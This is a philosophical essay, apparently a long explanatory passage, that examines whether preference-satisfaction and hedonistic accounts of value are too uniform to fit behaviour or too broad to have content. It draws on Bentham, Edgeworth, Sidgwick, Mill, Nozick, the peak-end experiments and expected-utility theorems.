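# Preference-satisfaction accounts of value: too uniform to fit behaviour or too broad to say anything?

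## Three meanings of "utility" and the dilemma they create

A preference-satisfaction account of value holds that what is good for someone is for the things they prefer to come about. The view comes from utilitarianism and economics. Utilitarianism is the moral theory that people should do whatever brings about the greatest amount of good. Economics took the word "utility" from the utilitarians and then changed its meaning. Jeremy Bentham, who first stated utilitarianism clearly in the eighteenth century, thought that a person's good consists in having pleasure and avoiding pain. Most modern authors find that too narrow, and many of them have replaced pleasure with preferences.

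Economists seem to have moved from pleasure to preferences before philosophers did. According to Broome's *Modern utilitarianism*, W. S. Jevons still wrote about pleasure and pain when he brought Bentham's ideas into economics in the 1870s. In the early twentieth century, his successors wrote about preferences instead. This gave them a neater theory, and they claimed that they could observe preferences but not pleasure. Utilitarian philosophers then adopted the approach from economists.

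The change from pleasure to preferences removed some old objections and brought a new one. Pleasure is one kind of thing, and much human conduct does not seem to aim at it. People can prefer anything, so a theory built on preferences fits nearly all conduct, and we may learn little from it. Whether this objection is sound depends partly on the meaning of "utility", which has had at least three meanings.

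### Preferences, orderings and numbers

A preference is a comparative attitude that ranks one option above, below or level with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a "subjective comparative evaluation" of the form "A prefers X to Y". The comparison is essential. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, imagines a thirsty woman who wants water, cola and beer. You could know every one of her wants in detail and still not know which drink to give her, because that depends on which she wants more than the others.

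Preferences form an ordering when they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone with job offers in Oslo and Lima who neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them has incomplete preferences. Preferences are transitive if whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the thirsty woman prefers beer to water and water to cola, transitivity requires that she prefer beer to cola.

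Real people's preferences are often incomplete, and many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences without violating the other requirements, especially transitivity.

A utility function assigns numbers to options, with a higher number for whichever option the person prefers. In symbols, u(A) > u(B) exactly when she prefers A to B. For the three drinks, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and −7, because only the order matters. The two conditions are needed because they hold for numbers. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, and "larger than" is never circular. A woman who preferred beer to water, water to cola and cola to beer would need u(beer) > u(water)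 > u(cola) > u(beer), which no numbers satisfy.

Utility numbers are derived from preferences. The economist John Harsanyi, who defended a preference-based utilitarianism, points out in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that modern economics relies on preferences for its explanations. He adds that economists could drop the word "utility" with only some inconvenience.

### What the word has meant

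In plain English, "utility" means usefulness. Bentham narrowed this to one sort of usefulness, "that property in any object, whereby it tends to produce" pleasure, happiness and the like, or to prevent their opposites. In his sense, utility is a property of things and actions. Classical utility is what those things and actions produce, pleasure minus pain, conceived as a single quantity that differs only in amount.

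After Jevons, "utility" came to mean the good produced rather than the tendency to produce it. Broome (1999) describes this shift in *Utility*, an article first published in 1991. Economists began to use "a person's utility" to mean her own good rather than her usefulness in promoting good around her. Utility in this second sense belongs to persons, and the word leaves open what their good consists in. Welfare economists still use it this way when they write the value of a state of society as W(u₁, u₂, … uₙ), where each u stands for how well off one person is. If W adds up the u's, they call it a utilitarian function.

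In the third sense, utility is a number that represents a ranking. Theories of consumers, markets and games all use utility in this sense, and none of them requires it to measure anybody's good.

A bitter medicine shows how the three meanings differ. It has utility in Bentham's sense if it tends to prevent pain. It raises the patient's utility, in the sense of her good, if recovery makes her life go better. But if she would rather not take it, her utility function assigns a lower number to taking it than to not taking it, whatever it would do for her.

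Economists noticed the problem early. A. C. Pigou, a founder of welfare economics, complained that "utility" naturally suggests satisfaction, while his colleagues used it for the intensity of a desire. Benicourt (2008), in *Amartya Sen's Misleading Conception of Utilitarianism*, quotes his replacement, "desiredness", which he chose because nobody could mistake it for an ethical term. Benicourt also quotes Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick to show that all three took happiness, not the fulfilment of desire, as their ethical standard. This fits Broome's history, in which preference came into utilitarianism from economics.

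People can slide between the meanings without using any jargon. In *Preference Satisfaction and the Good*, Philips recalls that he and his student friends once used a bite of a certain hamburger as their unit of pleasure and rated first kisses and cold swims against it. They disagreed about the ratings. Philips thinks each of them was really reporting how many bites he would give up for the kiss or the swim, so they recorded preferences when they had meant to measure pleasure.

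### How arguments slide from one meaning to another

Broome's complaint in *Utility* is that economists use one word both for a person's good and for a formal representation of her preferences, and that the ambiguity may have lured some of them into a preference-satisfaction account unawares. Three lines are enough to show how:

- A person prefers whatever has more utility for her.
- A person's utility is her good.
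- So a person prefers whatever is better for her.

If utility is the number that represents her ranking, the first line is true by definition. If utility is her good, the second line is true by definition. No single meaning makes both true by definition, and the conclusion is not trivial, because it is false whenever someone mistakenly prefers what is worse for her. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome gives the example of brushing his teeth. He brushes them thoroughly twice a day because he believes that this is good for them, but his dentist has begun to hint that it wears them out. If the dentist is right, Broome prefers what is worse for him, and we cannot settle whether the dentist is right by defining "utility".

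Broome thinks the double use of "utility" encourages economists in their view, but he allows that the view need not rest on a confusion. They may hold it as a theory of the good, or may assume that people form their preferences by asking what is better for them.

Broome's *Lessons from economics* describes a more technical mistake, which he thinks does more harm. In the theory of choice under risk, economists single out utility functions on which the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions has such a function. By definition, then, a person's preferences are neutral about risk to her utility. If we read "utility" as "good", it seems to follow that they are also neutral about risk to her good.

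A person can maximise expected utility even when her utility is not the amount of good she gets. Suppose that the goodness of a day for someone is the number of hours she spends on philosophy, and that she prefers one hour for certain to an even chance of two hours or none. A utility function equal to the number of hours cannot represent this preference, because it gives both options an expected utility of 1. The square root of the hours can represent it, because it gives the certain hour an expected utility of 1 and the gamble ½ × √2 + ½ × 0, or about 0.71.

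Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale "has nothing to do with welfare considerations". Harsanyi disagreed. In 1975 he argued that such a function does more than record a person's attitude to gambling. Because "as its name shows, it is a utility function", he thought it also measures how much importance she attaches to her various goals. Broome rightly objects that the name shows no such thing, but he adds that Harsanyi's own work supplied a much better argument for the same conclusion, so the conclusion may still be true.

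### The dilemma

In *Under which descriptions?*, the philosopher of decision Frederic Schick (1982) describes how the change of meaning affected utilitarianism. In the classical writers, people enjoy or pursue utilities, whereas in the modern ones they "set" utilities on outcomes by preferring some to others. These preferences "can be of any sort": for one's own pleasure, for other people's, or for something that pleases nobody. The theory thus lost its definite subject and can now be about anything. The dilemma, as an argument, runs as follows.

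1. An account of value built on utility either names one kind of good, such as pleasure, or counts as utility whatever a person prefers.
2. If it names one kind of good, people's behaviour does not fit it. (This is the uniformity objection.)
3. If it counts whatever a person prefers, it excludes nothing. (This is the emptiness objection.)
4. An account that people's behaviour does not fit is false, and an account that excludes nothing has no content.
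5. So every account of value built on utility is either false or without content.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Premise 1 looks weak because it leaves out intermediate positions. One might count only some preferences, or count them all but require that they fit together in certain ways. Each option restores some content but has a drawback.

Some utilitarians have broadened "utility" so far that it risks becoming empty. In their introduction to *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams (1982) give two examples from economists. James Mirrlees accepts a "rather elastic sense of utility" to make utilitarianism acceptable. Peter Hammond revises the valuation of outcomes to make room for rights, and still calls the result utility while admitting that it "may bear little relation to individual preferences". Sen and Williams ask how far anyone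 can take this and still keep the old name. Their question is fair, because no objection can count against a theory if its defenders redefine it each time.

Suppose a nurse makes three choices in one week. To keep a promise to a colleague, she works a shift she knows she will hate. She smokes, though she wishes she didn't want to. And she gives money to a cause whose results she will never learn. The shift is a problem for the view that people seek pleasure, because she expects it to be more painful than staying at home and works it anyway. The cigarettes are a problem for the view that whatever a person prefers is good for them, because it implies that smoking is good for her even though she would gladly lose the desire. The gift is another problem for the pleasure view, because she gives for the sake of results she can never enjoy.

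The gift also shows why "satisfaction" should not be read as a feeling. A preference is satisfied when what the person prefers comes about, even if she feels nothing. Broome gives the example of a parent who prefers that her children prosper after her death. If they do, her preference is satisfied, but she feels no satisfaction because she is dead.

### Three jobs for an account of value

Premise 4 assumes that an account of value must fit behaviour, but whether it must depends on what the account is for. In *The Ambiguity of "Utility"*, Friedman says that utility in philosophy belongs to a doctrine about how one ought to act, whereas an economist's utility function describes how one will act. Benicourt similarly distinguishes utility as an assumption about what is the case from utility as a standard for judging it. An account of value might be meant to explain behaviour, to say what is good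 for someone, or to set an objective for an agent, whether a public body or a machine.

When an account is used to explain behaviour, it fits if people make the choices it predicts, and it is empty if no choice could count against it. Both objections apply fully to this use. If people pursue pleasure, we should expect the nurse to stay at home, unless she finds some hidden pleasure in the shift. The view that people do what they prefer would have fit equally well if she had stayed in bed, provided we learn what she prefers only by watching what she does.

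Failing to fit behaviour is a much less serious problem for an account of what is good for someone. People choose badly, and sometimes they knowingly choose against their own interest for someone else's sake. A hedonist about the good can accept all the facts about the nurse's choices and still say that the shift made her worse off. Here, fitting behaviour can only mean agreeing with the choices people make for their own sake when they are thinking clearly and know the facts, because those choices are evidence of what is good for them.

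The emptiness objection changes too. If the nurse's choice defines her preference, "She chose what she preferred" excludes nothing, but "What she preferred was better for her" is a definite claim, and a doubtful one in the case of the cigarettes. Broome thinks the plain preference-satisfaction theory is obviously false, which it could not be if it had no content. He also rejects hedonism, but ranks it above the preference theory. The objection that remains is a lack of guidance. If the nurse asks whether she would do better to prefer something else, the plain theory gives her no grounds for calling her present preference a mistake.

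An objective fits behaviour if an agent that acts on it does what the people it serves want done, including in situations that nobody listed beforehand. It is empty if it leaves open what the agent should do. The University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2*, a set of course slides on utility theory, gives an example of why a designer might write down preferences and not simply a goal. An agent with only the goal "coffee" has no basis for choosing when there is no coffee, or when the coffee takes thirty minutes, but the ranking "coffee above orange juice above tea" lets it compare the alternatives. The general form of a utility function excludes no ranking, which is useful here because the designer wants a notation that will work for whatever ranking people turn out to have. Once somebody has filled in the numbers, the function excludes every available option except those with the highest utility.

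One can also let people's preferences settle what an agent does without thinking that satisfying those preferences is what is good for people. Broome describes a valley where a river is about to flood one side or the other. The government could build defences and tax the farmers for them, which would leave everyone modestly prosperous. Without defences, half the farmers will be ruined and the other half will grow rich. Every farmer opposes building because each optimistically thinks the water will probably go the other way. Not building cannot be better for all of them, because the river cannot be likely to spare both sides. Broome stipulates that building is the better option, but he is inclined to think that the government should not build, because all the farmers it answers to are opposed. His reason is democratic and does not depend on any theory of what is good for the farmers.

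The same distinction would matter in designing a machine to do the nurse's shopping. The machine will order cigarettes if its objective comes from what she has bought, but not if it comes from what she wishes she wanted. Both objectives are definite, so the emptiness objection gives no reason to choose between them, and the designer has to decide which of her attitudes the numbers should represent.

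## One quantity of pleasure, and the behaviour that does not fit it

A classical utilitarian would compare how much pleasure and how much pain the cigarettes cause, for the nurse and for everyone else, so he would not have to choose among her attitudes. He would need a way to measure pleasure, and both Bentham and the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed one.

### Adding up pleasure

Bentham explains how to measure pleasure in the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. The value of a pleasure to one person, considered by itself, depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Jevons later quoted this list in *The theory of political economy* when treating pleasure and pain as magnitudes. To account for an act's after-effects, Bentham adds fecundity, the chance that a pleasure leads to more pleasure, and purity, the chance that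 it does not lead to pain. Finally, he adds extent, the number of people the act affects.

To judge an act, we start with one person and list the pleasures and pains the act produces for them, both at first and later. We add up the pleasures and subtract the pains. Then we do the same for everybody else and add the balances together. Bentham did not expect anyone to do all this before every moral judgment, but he thought a judgment becomes more exact the closer it comes to this procedure.

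Suppose a woman can spend a five-hour evening at a concert or at home with a book, and we can rate how she feels at each moment, with zero meaning neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The concert gives her two hours at 5, followed by three hours of headache at −2, for a total of (2 × 5) − (3 × 2) = 4. The book gives her five hours at 1, for a total of 5, which is slightly higher even though no moment of reading is as pleasant as the music. Now add a friend who would get 6 from going to the concert with her and 2 from an evening alone. Counting both of them, the total is 10 if they go to the concert and 7 if she stays home.

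The numbers in this example are made up, and Bentham's chapter gives no unit for measuring pleasure. In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), Edgeworth proposed using the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, an idea he took from Gustav Fechner's experiments on how sensation grows with the strength of a stimulus. Edgeworth assumed that all such increases are equal, for every kind of pleasure and every person. An hour of a pleasure ten noticeable steps above zero is then worth five hours of a pleasure two steps above zero, or one hour of that weaker pleasure for five people. Total happiness is the sum of these steps over all people and all moments, which he wrote as ∫∫∫ dn dt dp, where dn stands for a person, dt for an instant and dp for one noticeable step of pleasure.

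In *Mathematical psychics*, Edgeworth imagined an instrument, the "hedonimeter", that would trace the height of someone's pleasure from moment to moment. Her happiness between two times is then the area between the curve and the zero line. The concert sum is the area for a curve that stays at 5 and then drops to −2. Nearness in time, which Bentham counted, no longer matters, since an hour of pleasure covers the same area whenever it comes.

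This theory's conclusions are unattractive, but they are definite enough to reject, so the theory isn't empty. Edgeworth assumed that each addition to a person's means adds less pleasure than the one before. He concluded that people with equal capacity for pleasure should get equal shares, and that people with more capacity should get more. He argued similarly that those with the greatest capacity for work should do so much more of it that they end up more tired than the rest. *Edgeworth’s exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) describes Edgeworth's project as an attempt to turn utilitarianism into an exact science based on psychophysics and evolutionary biology.

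The weak point is the unit of pleasure. Edgeworth assumed, as a practical axiom, that noticeable steps in pleasure are equal, and he admitted that this axiom was not proof against "metaphysical subtleties". He also defined pleasure as "preferable feeling", so the quantity that later economists replaced with preferences already depended on a notion of preference.

### Seeking pleasure and being better off

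Bentham opens his book by calling pain and pleasure "two sovereign masters" that point out what we ought to do and determine what we shall do. This combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. Psychological hedonism holds that people ultimately seek only pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Hedonism about the good holds that only pleasure is good for a person in itself, and only pain is bad. People might seek only pleasure even if knowledge were also good for them, or they might seek many things even if only pleasure were good for them.

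According to Heathwood's *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire* (2006), most psychological hedonists mean their claim as a factual one that would need laboratory evidence. Mill may be an exception. He called it "a physical and metaphysical impossibility" for someone's desire for a thing to be stronger or weaker than the pleasure she takes in the thought of it. If that were true because of what "desire" means, no conduct could count against it, and we would have to say that the nurse was drawn to the shift by its pleasantness, whatever she told us. Only the factual version is open to the uniformity objection. That version also needs to specify whether people choose the most pleasant option or the one they expect to be most pleasant, because someone who misremembers last year's holiday can choose what she expects to enjoy most and be wrong.

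### What do pleasures have in common?

The sums above assume that music, reading and headaches can all be measured on a single scale. The classical utilitarian Henry Sidgwick looked for a feeling that could provide this scale and did not find one. Shaver (2016) reconstructs Sidgwick's reasoning in *Sidgwick on Pleasure*.

Sidgwick's contemporaries Herbert Spencer and Alexander Bain had understood a pleasure as a feeling we try to keep. But how strongly a feeling moves us to act does not always match how pleasant it is. Someone lying in a warm bath feels pleasure and has no impulse to do anything. One might answer that the impulse is latent and would show itself if somebody pulled the plug. Sidgwick also noted, however, that exciting pleasures move us more strongly than their pleasantness warrants, and that people struggle to escape tickling that hurts them slightly or not at all. He then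 considered whether pleasure might be a simple quality of feeling, like sweetness, but the only quality he could find common to all pleasures was that we take them to be desirable. So he defined pleasure as a feeling that the person who has it apprehends, at least implicitly, as desirable or, when she is comparing, as preferable.

*Varieties of Hedonism* (2002) agrees with Sidgwick that pleasures do not all share a single feeling. A barefoot walk with one's love, a tense win at tennis and a good burger seem to have so little in common that we hardly understand an instruction to maximise the sensation they share. The paper also borrows an argument from the philosopher William Alston. As sensations grow stronger, they tend to crowd everything else out of our attention. If enjoyment were a sensation, a pianist who enjoyed her playing more would find it harder to concentrate on the piece, but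 she finds it easier.

*The utilitarian fallacy* (1995) argues that grammar leads us to expect a feeling common to all pleasures. Because "pleasure" is a noun, we look for the thing it names. But "pleasant" mostly expresses approval and need not imply a particular feeling, much as "awful" no longer implies that something inspires awe.

Introspection is weak evidence, and physiology slightly supports the single-feeling view. Opiates relieve bodily pain and also reduce signs of distress in animals separated from their companions. This suggests that grief and the pain of a burnt hand share some brain mechanisms, though it doesn't follow that they feel alike.

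A hedonist could also insist that there is such a sensation and that we would all be best off with as much of it as possible, but she would then have to explain why we should care about it. *Varieties of Hedonism* repeats Peter Railton's joke about a theory on which things are good for you to the extent that they are full of cholesterol. That theory has a definite quantity to measure, but the quantity has nothing to do with how well anyone's life goes. If the hedonist instead widens "pleasure" to cover every experience that people value for its own sake, she no longer has a quantity to measure.

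Sidgwick's definition of pleasure exposed him to a version of the emptiness objection. T. H. Green and F. H. Bradley complained that if pleasure is desirable feeling, and the good is what is desirable, then "pleasure is the ultimate good" is a tautology. Shaver concedes that Sidgwick sometimes wrote carelessly enough to deserve this objection. But on Sidgwick's considered view, pleasure is feeling that *appears* desirable. A Stoic can agree that pleasure appears desirable but deny that it is, so the claim that pleasure is good could be false. The claim that nothing else is good is stronger still, because it excludes virtue.

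### Mill's higher pleasures

John Stuart Mill remained a hedonist but held that some pleasures are better than others in quality. He counted one pleasure as higher than another if people who know both well prefer it so strongly that they "would not resign it for any quantity" of the other.

A judge who would not trade the higher pleasure for any quantity of the lower is not adding pleasures as Edgeworth does. Suppose an hour of the higher pleasure is worth 1,000 and an hour of the lower is worth 1. On Edgeworth's rule, n hours of the lower are worth n, so 1,001 hours of it outweigh the hour of the higher. If the lower pleasure is worth less than that but more than zero, it takes more hours, but some number is still enough. Mill could reply that extra hours of the lower pleasure count for less and less, so that their total never reaches 1,000. Or he could rank lives by their higher pleasures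 first and use the lower ones only to break ties, which is how *Varieties of Hedonism* reads some of his passages. Either way, he gives up the rule that n times the duration has n times the value.

Elizabeth Anderson found a further difficulty, which the same paper quotes with approval. She would not give up the pleasure of reading fiction for any amount of chocolate, or the pleasure of chocolate for any amount of fiction. By Mill's test, each pleasure would be higher than the other. So the test doesn't reliably detect rank, though it may detect a difference in kind, or perhaps incomparability (where neither option is better and they are not equally good). Mill also needed his judges' preferences to determine which pleasure was greater in value, as Edgeworth and Sidgwick needed "preferable" to say what pleasure was. All three remained hedonists about the good, but they couldn't compare pleasures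 without appealing to preference.

### The experience machine

The problems so far have been about comparing experiences. In 1974 Robert Nozick asked whether people care only about experiences. He described a machine that could give you any experience you liked by stimulating your brain. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. Many people say they would not plug in for life. If they mean it, they want to do certain things and be a certain sort of person, not just feel as if they had.

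This is evidence about what people want. To use it against hedonism about the good, we have to ask which life would be best for the person who lives it. *Varieties of Hedonism* asks this about a simpler case, in which electrodes give someone as much pleasure as possible. A hedonist may suspect that we look down on this person for moral reasons, because he does nothing for anyone else, and that we mistake this for a judgment about how well he is doing. The paper rejects this explanation because people practised at separating the two kinds of judgment still think there are better lives to lead. That is a fair answer, though the hedonist will wonder how well anyone can separate them.

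In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard changed the starting point by asking students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place in such a machine, and to say whether they wanted to leave. When he gave them no details about their life outside, nearly half chose to stay. When he told them that they were really prisoners, most chose to stay. If people simply valued reality above experience, their starting point should make no difference, so some of the usual refusal to enter the machine probably comes from attachment to the life they already have. This doesn't rescue psychological hedonism, because about half of those who knew nothing about their life outside wanted to leave, though nobody had promised them more pleasure there.

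### Cold water, pay and sleep

Thought experiments don't show how people behave when the pain is real. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial used the other hand and began the same way, but the student then kept his hand in the water for 30 more seconds while it warmed to about 15 °C, which most of them still found unpleasant. The only difference that should have mattered was the extra 30 seconds of pain. The experimenters varied which trial came first, then told the students there would be a third trial and let them choose which of the two to repeat.

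Twenty-two of the 32 students picked the long trial. If they had been minimising their pain, none of them would have. During the trials they had turned a dial to report their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14, and at 60 seconds the average was about 8.4 in both trials. In the last half-minute of the long trial it fell by 2.65 points. If we add up discomfort over time in Edgeworth's manner, using rough averages of 8 points for the first minute and 7 after that, the short trial comes to 480 point-seconds and the long trial to 690.

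Kahneman and colleagues think that people judge a past episode by something close to the average of its worst moment and its last. Calculated from the dial readings at 60 seconds and at the end, that average is about 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one, so the long trial leaves the better memory. The same pattern appeared in an earlier experiment, in which people read ratings of someone else's discomfort, taken every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, which is the same episode without its last five minutes. These judgments break the rule that more misery makes an episode worse, which Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) say "has the force of a logical principle".

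The cold-water experiment was small, but 24 of 37 people made the same choice when it was repeated without the dial. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled the research on such judgments and found that the worst and last moments had a large effect, stronger than that of duration. They also found that the plain average of the whole episode predicts people's judgments about as well. The evidence that duration has a weak effect is therefore more secure than the evidence that the peak and the end have a special role. The weak effect of duration is the problem for the classical measure, because Bentham's sum, unlike an average, depends on how many moments there were.

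This counts against psychological hedonism if it claims that people choose the less painful option, but not if it claims only that they aim at less pain. The students did not choose the less painful trial, but they almost always chose the one they remembered as less painful, so they may well have been aiming at less pain and missing. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake, and doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the water. The result does not support a plain preference-satisfaction account either. If a preference is whatever a person chooses, the students preferred the longer trial, and the account implies that 30 more seconds of pain were good for them.

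In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested whether people choose what they expect to make them happiest. They described pairs of options to 2,699 people (patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell) and asked which option they would choose and which would make them happier. A few groups answered only one of the questions, as a check. In one pair, the first job pays $80,000 and leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep, and the second pays $140,000 and leaves time for six.

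Overall, the two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time. The table shows some of the pairs. The rows for students leave out those who expected no difference in happiness.

| Options (who answered) | Same answer to both questions | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more income (patients) | 87% | 12% | 1% |
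| More sleep or more income (national sample) | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| More sleep or more income (students) | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Following an interest or a practical career (students) | 62% | 35% | 3% |
| Selective college or sociable college (students) | 75% | 3% | 22% |
| Apple or orange (students) | 95% | 3% | 2% |

Careless answers would produce about as many mismatches in one direction as in the other, as happened with the apple and the orange, which the experimenters had included as a check. In the other rows, nearly all the mismatches go one way. More than a third of the students expected to be happier following an interest but would take the practical career. In all seven pairs where one option offered more money, more people chose that option than expected it to make them happier.

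Benjamin and colleagues compared people's choices with those people's own forecasts of their happiness, so the cold-water mistake does not explain the mismatch. A hedonist cannot easily appeal to a hidden pleasure either, because if a student would feel guilty about disappointing her parents, her forecast of which life would be happier should already include the guilt. When the experimenters asked about other parts of life, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status all helped to explain choices beyond what expected happiness explained. But people did not always give up happiness for something nobler. When the patients had to choose between a concert and a duty, more of them would go to the concert despite expecting to be happier with the duty than would do the duty despite expecting to be happier at the concert.

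Expected happiness was still by far the best single predictor of choice. The 83 per cent figure also depends on the options offered. The experimenters wrote some of the pairs because they thought happiness might not be the only consideration, and agreement was lowest in the pairs modelled on decisions that students called important. The choices were hypothetical, and a "happier life" in a survey need not match the area under Edgeworth's curve. Psychological hedonism therefore does rather well as an approximation, but it fails as the claim that people seek only pleasure, and a larger survey is unlikely to change that.

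The neuroscientist Kent Berridge gives a reason to expect such gaps. He separates wanting, the pull of a reward, from liking, the pleasure of getting it. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain will not seek food and can starve beside it, yet they lick their lips as other rats do when an experimenter puts sugar on their tongues. On his view, dopamine drives wanting but is not needed for liking. The evidence is indirect, because researchers have to infer a rat's pleasure from its face. But if human brains work similarly, addiction can increase the pull of a cigarette without making it any more enjoyable, which would fit the nurse's wish to be rid of her desire. It would also support Sidgwick's remark that some pleasures attract us more than they please us.

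### Defining pleasure by desire

Some hedonists respond by giving up the search for a common feeling and using desire to unify pleasures instead. On a first version of this theory, a sensation is a pleasure if and only if the person who has it wants to be having it. Heathwood's counterexample is someone who cleans a cut with rubbing alcohol and wants to feel the sting because it is a sign that the alcohol is working. The sting still hurts, so the desire has to be intrinsic, meaning that the person wants the sensation for its own sake.

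On this theory, a massage and the taste of beer feel different but are both pleasures because we want to be feeling them. The theory also explains why pleasure and pain are opposites. Middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo are different sensations but not opposites, and if pain is also just a sensation, it is hard to see what would make it the opposite of pleasure. But wanting something to be so is plainly opposed to wanting it not to be so. Heathwood adds that desire and aversion share a scale, which would let us weigh pleasures against pains. That helps only if we can compare how strongly two people desire things, which seems no easier than comparing their pleasures.

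The theory restores a common element, but that element comes from the preference account, as Heathwood says. If he is right, a form of hedonism is a version of the desire theory of value, and the two supposed rivals "are not such great rivals after all". The premise that utility is either one kind of good or whatever people prefer then seems to offer a less clear-cut choice.

This sort of hedonism still leaves out much of what people prefer, because it counts only a person's attitudes to her own experience. The nurse's gift to a distant cause adds nothing to her good unless it changes how she feels, and a parent gets no benefit from children who prosper after her death. The theory also counts what a person favours during an experience, not what she later chooses. Its result in the cold-water experiment would therefore match Bentham's, since the students presumably disliked each of the extra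 30 seconds as it passed. These limits give the theory some content, but it still does not fit behaviour, because people refuse the machine and take the practical career even though these choices are no more pleasant under the new definition.

Pallies and Dietz, in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, raise a problem for every theory of this type. They ask whether the attitude the theory uses, such as desiring or favouring, always involves feeling a certain way.

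If it doesn't, two people could feel exactly alike and differ in the attitude. Amy spends a delightful day at an amusement park. Twin Amy has precisely the same experiences but is averse to everything that Amy favours. The theory implies that Amy's day is wonderful and her twin's is miserable, though the two days feel exactly the same. Bob loses his job, breaks a toe and cries himself to sleep. The theory implies that a twin with the same experiences could be having a lovely time. Pallies and Dietz cannot make sense of this, and it is hard to disagree with them. A defender might say that a difference in attitude would soon affect what a person thinks and feels. That makes such twins unlikely, but the defender can rule them out only by saying that the attitude *necessarily* affects experience.

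Suppose that anyone who has the attitude also has some feeling from a certain range. Since every pleasure involves the attitude, every pleasure then involves a feeling from that range. The theory avoids the problem of the twins, but its defenders can no longer complain that pleasures have nothing in common in how they feel, which was their main argument against the older view.

Defenders of the desire theory sometimes point to ordinary differences in taste, such as some people loving spicy food and others hating it. This would help if both groups had the same experience and differed only in their attitude to it, but the burning may well feel different to someone who enjoys it. Defenders might still save the theory by accepting the twins, or by accepting the common range of feelings and claiming that desire explains it. But they can't use Sidgwick's failure to find a common feeling as support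 for the theory without further argument.

### Hedonism without the psychology

A hedonist can avoid most of the behavioural evidence by giving up psychological hedonism and keeping only her claim about the good, which bad choices do not refute. This reply is convincing in the cold-water case. She says that the students who repeated the long trial made themselves worse off, and they would probably agree if they saw the two curves.

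If she replies this way, however, she must give up an argument of Bentham's. He appealed to conduct when he defended his measure in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, saying that people already follow it wherever they see their own interest clearly. Everyone agrees, for instance, that an estate in land is worth more if one will hold it longer, is surer to get it, or will get it sooner. If such agreement supports hedonism, then clear-headed disagreement has to count against it.

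The students who would take the practical career expected to be less happy in it. Some may have been thinking of their families, and a choice made for other people tells us little about the chooser's own good. Others may have given money too much weight, as some of the psychologists whom Benjamin and colleagues discuss believe people do when they try to choose sensibly. A hedonist can fairly set both groups aside. That leaves the people who want purpose or control in their own lives and would accept somewhat less happiness to get it. She has to say that they are wrong about their own good, and she needs a reason other than her theory.

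A hedonist who gives up the theory of motives still has to explain how pleasure is measured. "The most pleasure" is also a quantity in a theory of the good, so she has to say what single quantity she is measuring when she compares an hour of music with an hour of headache.

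## How any set of choices can be made to maximise something

A preference theorist does not face the hedonist's problem of what to measure, because she derives her numbers from a person's ranking. Two theorems state when she can do this. Neither requires people to want anything in particular, so the numbers fit much behaviour that the pursuit of pleasure does not explain. Critics have asked whether they would fit every possible pattern of behaviour.

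### From a ranking to numbers

A person who faces finitely many options, none involving risk, has a utility function if and only if her preferences are complete and transitive. We can construct the function by giving each option one point for every option she does not prefer to it, including itself. If she ranks beer above water and water above cola, beer scores 3, water 2 and cola 1. Whenever she prefers A to B, A scores higher, because transitivity guarantees that A gets every point B gets, and A also gets a point for itself that B does not.

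With infinitely many options, a complete and transitive ranking may not have a utility function. A woman might care first about her health and let money decide only between equally healthy lives, where both can vary continuously. At any level of health, more money has to raise her utility, so each level needs its own stretch of numbers. The stretches can't overlap, because she prefers better health however much money is involved. Each stretch would therefore contain a fraction that no other stretch contains, but there are more levels of health than fractions, so no utility function can represent her ranking. Economists usually exclude such rankings by assuming that anyone who prefers A to B also prefers anything close enough to A to anything close enough to B.

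The numbers represent only the order of the options. *Rationality in Economics* suggests that economists might have been less confused if they had learned to speak of all the functions that represent a ranking instead of picking one. The numbers also can't explain the ranking, since they only restate it. Saying that the woman took the beer because it had a utility of 3 means only that she ranked it above two other drinks. The heat of the day might explain why she ranked it there.

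### Adding chances

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem extends this method to gambles. It requires complete and transitive preferences over gambles as well as certainties, and it adds two conditions:

- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some chance p at which she is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives her A with chance p and C otherwise.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers some chance of A, and otherwise C, to the same chance of B, and otherwise C. If she is indifferent between A and B, she is indifferent between those two gambles.

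A person has a utility function on which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility if and only if she meets all four conditions. We can choose only the function's zero and unit, as with a temperature scale.

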